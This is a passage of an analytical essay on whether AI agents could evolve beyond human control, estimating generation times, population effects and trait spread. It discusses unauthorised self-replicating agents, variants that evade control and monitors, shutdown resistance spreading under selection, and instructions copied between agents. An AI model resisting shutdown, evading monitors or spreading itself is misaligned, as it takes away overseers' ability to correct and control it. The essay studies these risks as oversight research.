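Anthropic expects that some agents will eventually run outside human control, and it calls slow replicators a "bellwether" for faster and more aggressive ones (quoted in The Indian Express, *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*). Such replicators would show that people had lost control of some copying, but they would not necessarily be evolving. If criminals kept improving them, the criminals would be choosing which versions were copied, as breeders do.

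The clearest sign of an ecosystem would be an inherited change that no person chose, spreading through several generations of unauthorised copies because it helped them persist or multiply. The two sides disagree about how near this is, so it would help if they agreed in advance on what sign to look for.

To tell whether a change was sent out by a person or arose during copying, investigators could collect copies on different dates and reconstruct their family tree from differences in their weights and files. An update sent out by a criminal would probably appear in many branches at about the same time, while a change that arose during copying would begin in one branch, which would then outgrow the others.

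A single branch could still have grown by luck. The evidence would be much stronger if the same change appeared independently in five branches and became more common in all of them. If the change had no effect on copying and was equally likely to become more or less common in each branch, it would become more common in all five only about 3% of the time. Investigators could then run versions with and without the change on an isolated network and count the copies each one left.

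## How machine time compares with human time

An inherited change usually takes many generations to become common, and whether that takes days or centuries depends on how long a generation lasts. People who say that AI will evolve quickly often confuse generation length with how fast AI systems think and how many of them exist.

Comparing machine time with human time takes three separate measures. Subjective time measures how fast one system thinks by converting its thinking into the time a human would need to do it. Agent-years measure how much a whole population runs, and one agent-year is one agent running for one calendar year. The number of generations shows how many times selection could have acted.

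Suppose 1,000 identical agents each think ten times as fast as a person for one day. Each agent experiences 10 days of subjective time, for a total of 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Measured by the clock, they have run for about 2.7 agent-years. But if nobody copies, alters or discards any of them, no generation has passed and the population has not evolved.

### How fast one system thinks

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively claim that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. They calculate a mind's subjective duration by multiplying clock time by the speed at which the mind runs, and they count the number of copies separately. Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, quotes an example from Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky of an uploaded mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast as the original brain. The outside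 world would seem to slow down by the same factor, so a cup that takes half a second to hit the floor would seem to fall for more than eight minutes.

Bostrom and Shulman are discussing conscious experience, and it is not clear what makes time feel long or short. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen argues that no known account of felt duration makes it plausible that felt duration matters in itself for welfare. We can study selection without settling that question, because what matters for selection is how much a system can work out before somebody acts, whether or not it feels anything.

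Commercial language models typically produce between 50 and 200 tokens a second. At 80 tokens a second, with each token counted as three-quarters of an English word, a model writes 3,600 words a minute. If a person reads 240 words a minute and types 40, an hour of the model's output would take them 15 hours to read or 90 hours to type.

Both ratios only roughly measure relative thinking speed. People do much of their thinking without putting it into words, and a model may write hundreds of words to work out a step that a person sees immediately. Agents also spend time waiting for programs to run. If an agent could do 15 hours of reading-speed work in an hour but spends half of that hour waiting, it does 7.5 hours' worth.

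Forecast speeds for future minds are much higher. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) outlines the premise of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a society of emulated human minds. Hanson guessed that a typical emulation would run about 1,000 times as fast as a human brain, so it would experience about 83 years in a calendar month.

In *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, Jacob Cannell estimated that an electronic mind could think a million times faster than a human. He estimated that the brain's neurons go through about 1,000 cycles for each second of thought. Electronic circuits with a similar design could run at billions of cycles a second, so a mind made of them would experience a subjective year about every 30 seconds.

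Present models are far less efficient than that with their cycles. If a model produces 80 tokens a second on a chip that runs at 2 billion cycles a second, each token takes 25 million cycles. In the discussion of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, one commenter estimates that manufacturers could already build hardware that runs AI up to a million times as fast as people, though at great expense. An escaped AI system without access to such hardware would be far slower than systems that had it.

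Cannell focused mainly on how faster thinking makes communication delays seem longer. A signal between distant computers takes about a quarter of a second, which would seem like almost three days to a mind running a million times as fast as ours. Before the telegraph, groups of people developed new ideas and ways of speaking faster than they could exchange them, so their cultures and languages drifted apart. Cannell expects very fast minds to diverge in the same way. He thinks a world government or any other single power would be unlikely or impossible at a billion times human speed. Faster chips would make the problem worse, and Sandberg (2018) finds in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that computing is still far from its physical speed limits.

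If Cannell is right, Bostrom's singleton would have difficulty stopping AI evolution, because its orders would seem to fast AIs to take days or years to arrive. But isolation only makes groups different, and selection would still have to favour some of them over others. Readers of Cannell's post also pointed out that a fast mind can wait for a reply or run more slowly. Current systems don't pose this difficulty, because at 15 times human speed the quarter-second delay would seem to last less than four seconds.

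Bostrom and Shulman also worry that if wars and revolutions continued at their historical intervals, but in digital time, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them. If an upheaval came every 50 subjective years and minds ran at Hanson's 1,000 times human speed, there would be one every 18 days.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett rejects this reasoning because he thinks the rate of good decisions matters more than the speed of thought. He imagines a society whose members think 100 times as fast as we do but each make only one decision per century, and he would expect it to have fewer wars than ours. He also points out a tradeoff between speed and quality. GPT-4 was slower than GPT-3.5, yet many people preferred it because its answers were better. For the most important and complicated tasks, Barnett expects AI systems to stay within about 10 to 100 times human speed. One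 critic replied that an economy that doubled every few weeks would need far faster processing than that.

Barnett's objection is even stronger for evolution than for war, because an agent that thinks for a subjective century between two rounds of copying undergoes no selection in that time.

Fast thinking supports the view that reasoning can produce a drive without selection, because a capable system might do all the necessary reasoning during its operator's lunch break. Thinking speed alone gives less support to the arguments of Hendrycks and Müller's group. It makes breeding harder mainly because developers have less time to examine what a system has done before it acts again.

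### Many agents are not one fast mind

According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. If that many agents ran all year at a human pace, they would put in about 131,000 working years, since a calendar year has 8,760 hours and a working year about 2,000. At the 15-fold reading speed, the total would be nearly 2 million.

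Such populations can grow very quickly. The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that roughly 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at once in August 2025. Its page *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* says that AI can achieve in minutes the population growth that takes humans centuries, provided the computers are available. It also cautions that one AI instance is unlikely to be much like one person.

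A million agents working for a day do as much work as one agent working for about 2,740 years. But the single agent could build each result on the ones before it, while the million agents can't use results that the others won't have until the end of the day. They also finish with a million sets of notes, each covering one day's experience, and somebody has to combine them.

Amdahl's law gives the size of the loss. If a fraction f of a job can run in parallel on N agents and the rest has to happen in order, the job goes faster by a factor of

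1 / [(1 − f) + f/N]

With f at 0.9 and a million agents, the factor is just under 10, so a job that takes one agent ten days would take the million agents about one day. A hundred agents would give a factor of 9.2, so the other 999,900 add very little.

Some jobs divide almost perfectly among many agents. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a password in a day. A million agents guessing independently would almost certainly find it within a day. But agents with the same weights may make the same mistakes, so a million attempts at a harder problem may be worth far fewer than a million independent ones.

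Anthropic's progress also suggests that an agent's working year is worth less than a researcher's, because the estimated speedup, though large, is small compared with 131,000 working years. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the increase. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research, but says it is hard to know exactly how much.

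Researchers disagree about how much faster staff would have to work to double the rate of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a factor of about 5 would be enough, and says a model from the AI Futures Project implies about 8. Anthropic's estimate, which the post disputes, was closer to 40. All three figures are well above 2 because part of the work is waiting for experiments and computers.

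A large population matters for selection mostly because it produces rare variants sooner. If one prompt rewrite in a million creates a trait, and a program rewrites every agent's prompt hourly, 30,000 agents will produce one with the trait about every 33 hours. Twenty agents would take almost six years.

The carrier's descendants spread no faster in a larger population, so they take longer to reach half of it. With a 10% advantage, a single carrier's descendants need about 97 generations to reach half of a population of 10,000, and about 145 to reach half of a population of a million.

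Large populations also make more decisions than people can review. Mint reports more than a billion agent decisions at Anthropic in August. If these came from the same 30,000 agents, each made about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. An automatic monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. About 50 cases a week reached a person, which is one case for every 50 working years of decisions at an assumed human pace.

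A large population is more likely to contain a rare variant that evades control, and people are less likely to notice it. This is the best support that population size gives Müller and colleagues' argument. But the size of Anthropic's population doesn't show that such a variant exists or that it would leave more copies than other variants. A large population can also help a breeder find rare desirable traits.

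### How long 97 generations take

According to the formula for a constant inherited advantage, a trait with a 10% advantage takes 97 generations to spread from 1 carrier in 10,000 to half the population, and a trait with a 1% advantage takes 926. The table converts these generation counts into calendar time for five kinds of population.

| Population | One generation | 97 generations | 926 generations |
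|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Agents with rewritten prompts** | 1 hour | 4 days | 39 days |
| **Lenski's bacteria** | 3.6 hours | 15 days | 139 days |
| **Replicators on household devices** | 3 days | 10 months | 7.6 years |
| **Leading AI models** | About 7 weeks | 14 years | 132 years |
| **Humans** | 25 years | 2,400 years | 23,000 years |

The one-hour generation for prompts is an assumption. A program can rewrite a prompt in seconds, so the length of a generation depends mainly on how long the agents have to work before the program can compare them. The simulated market compared agents on arithmetic questions, which take very little time. The three days for replicators is the doubling time used earlier to illustrate Zhou and Freeman's forecast, and nobody has observed such a population.

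For leading models, the table uses Epoch AI's 2026 figure of roughly seven changes of leader a year. This is only a rough stand-in for generations, because a new leader often comes from a different company and may inherit little from the old one. If a single company released a successor every four months, 97 generations would take about 32 years. But companies also compare many candidates before each release, and outsiders never see those rounds of selection.

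The time also depends on how common the trait is at the start. Only a few companies make leading models, so a trait cannot start with 1 carrier in 10,000. If 1 model in 20 had the trait and a 10% advantage, the formula would give 31 generations for the trait to reach half the models, or a little over four years at seven generations a year. But in a population that small, luck could easily outweigh the advantage.

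Richard Lenski, one of the researchers behind the Avida study, has also run the best-known evolution experiment on living things. In 1988 he put *E. coli* bacteria into 12 flasks. Each day, his group moves 1% of each population into fresh broth, where it grows back a hundredfold. That takes 6.6 doublings, or generations. After about 31,000 generations, one of the 12 populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate when oxygen was present. The other 11 had not, despite having the same food and a similar number of generations.

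The table's 97 generations cover only the spread of an existing trait, and Lenski's result suggests that a new drive could take much longer to appear. The 31,000 generations in his result would take about three and a half years at one generation an hour, and more than 4,000 years at seven generations a year.

Boudry's estimates for how long a drive takes to evolve range from thousands of generations to millions. At one generation an hour, 3,000 generations would take about four months and a million would take 114 years. At seven generations a year, even 3,000 would take more than 400 years.

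Slow turnover among leading models therefore supports Boudry and Friederich, since breeders have weeks or months to examine each generation and decades to notice a trend. Fast turnover among prompts and agent files supports Hendrycks and Müller's group, because a trait could become common between monthly reviews, but only if the turnover happens where people don't control the copying.

Real lineages, such as the 40-generation families on Hugging Face, are much shorter than the formula requires. Over 40 generations, a 10% advantage multiplies a trait's odds by about 45, so a trait found in 1 model in 10,000 would still be in less than 1 in 200.

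### What shortens the path

Biological evolution depends on random mutations that happen to be useful, but AI systems and their developers can aim for useful changes, which is called directed variation. *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, which shares Landry and Ellen's view of AI evolution, argues that the slow history of life is therefore a poor guide to AI. A learning system computes new code from its existing code and outside input, so selection acts on variants that intelligent search has already produced.

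Directed variation mainly shortens the wait for a useful variant to appear. Suppose a population makes 1,000 copies per generation and a useful change gives a 10% advantage. Chance eliminates about 91% of such variants while they are rare. If one copy in a million has the change, a variant that will survive takes about 11,000 generations to appear on average. If a language model proposes the changes and one in 1,000 works, the average wait falls to about 11 generations. In either case, the successful variant then needs about 72 more generations to reach half the population.

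A trait can also spread faster when agents inherit learned changes. In this example, the trait again starts in 1 agent in 10,000, but in each generation 1% of the copies of agents without it pick it up and pass it on. It then reaches half the population in 69 generations with no selection, compared with 97 for a trait with a 10% advantage and no learning. With both learning and the 10% advantage, it takes about 24. A rapid rise could therefore support the view that training and use produce most drives.

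Human history may contain the largest example of this effect. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope examines the argument that AI abilities will jump suddenly because human abilities did. According to *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he attributes the human jump to culture, which let people pass on part of what they learned during their lives. People no longer had to wait for genes to encode each improvement.

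AI development shows the same difference. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on reproducing research results that AI systems passed about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated 15 months later. If the leading model changes seven times a year, 15 months is about nine generations. A trait with a 10% advantage per generation would grow from 20% to only 37% of a population in that time. Developers got the larger change by training models for it and reusing what had worked.

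An agent can also copy code from an agent that is not its ancestor. Bacteria acquire genes this way too, but they generally have to be close together, whereas an agent can send a file across the world in seconds. If an instruction started in one agent, and every agent that had it passed it to one other agent each hour, half of a population of 10,000 would have it after roughly 13 hours, even if no agent had any offspring.

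Borrowing weakens the connection between a trait and the success of the agents that carry it. An instruction that leads other agents to copy it could spread even if it made them worse at their jobs and their owners shut them down early, as long as each agent passed it on first. The instruction's own fitness would be the number of files it was copied into. But borrowing also mixes lines of descent, which is why Boudry and Friederich think it weakens selection.

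### What lengthens the path

Changing a model's weights costs much more than changing its prompt. Each agent in Vallinder and Hughes's $10 run of the donation game cost roughly 8 cents. At that price, 97 generations of 1,000 agents would cost about $8,000. Fine-tuning each agent, at an assumed $100, would raise the total to nearly $10 million. If 20 companies each trained a new model from scratch every generation, at an assumed $100 million per model, 97 generations would cost $194 billion. At three months per model, those generations would take about 24 years.

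Goals that depend on the weights should therefore evolve more slowly than goals that a prompt can create. That gives developers more time to find goals in the weights, but a fast-changing prompt can still bring out a tendency that training already put there.

Hardware limits population size and thinking speed together. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, according to a summary in *Our latest work*. When computers are scarce, their owners must choose between more agents and faster ones. Hardware that can run 450,000 agents at human pace could run roughly 30,000 at 15 times that pace. Scarcity doesn't by itself slow the turnover of generations, because new copies can replace old ones in a population of constant size.

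The slowest part of a generation of AI systems can be waiting for events in the outside world. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives Anthropic's examples of things that even self-improving AI could not speed up, such as learning what a drug does over decades of use or holding an election before its legal date. If the number of successors an AI system leaves depends on how its clients' medicines perform after ten years, a generation lasts at least ten years, however fast the systems think.

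Self-preservation in particular is likely to spread slowly. A tendency to resist shutdown gives an agent no advantage until somebody tries to shut it down, and it may be a disadvantage before then. Suppose the tendency gives a 10% advantage in the one generation in 100 when operators attempt a shutdown, and has no effect the rest of the time. It would need 9,700 generations to spread from 1 agent in 10,000 to half the population. With hourly generations, that is about 13 months, compared with four days if the advantage applied in every generation. A tendency to gather computing time, which might help with every task, would spread much faster.

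People who control copying can also lengthen generations. If a company let its agents revise their notes at any time but allowed new agents to inherit those revisions only once a month, 97 generations would take eight years. The agents could still think quickly and run in large numbers. The rule would not stop agents from passing harmful instructions directly to one another, so the company would have to control that as well.
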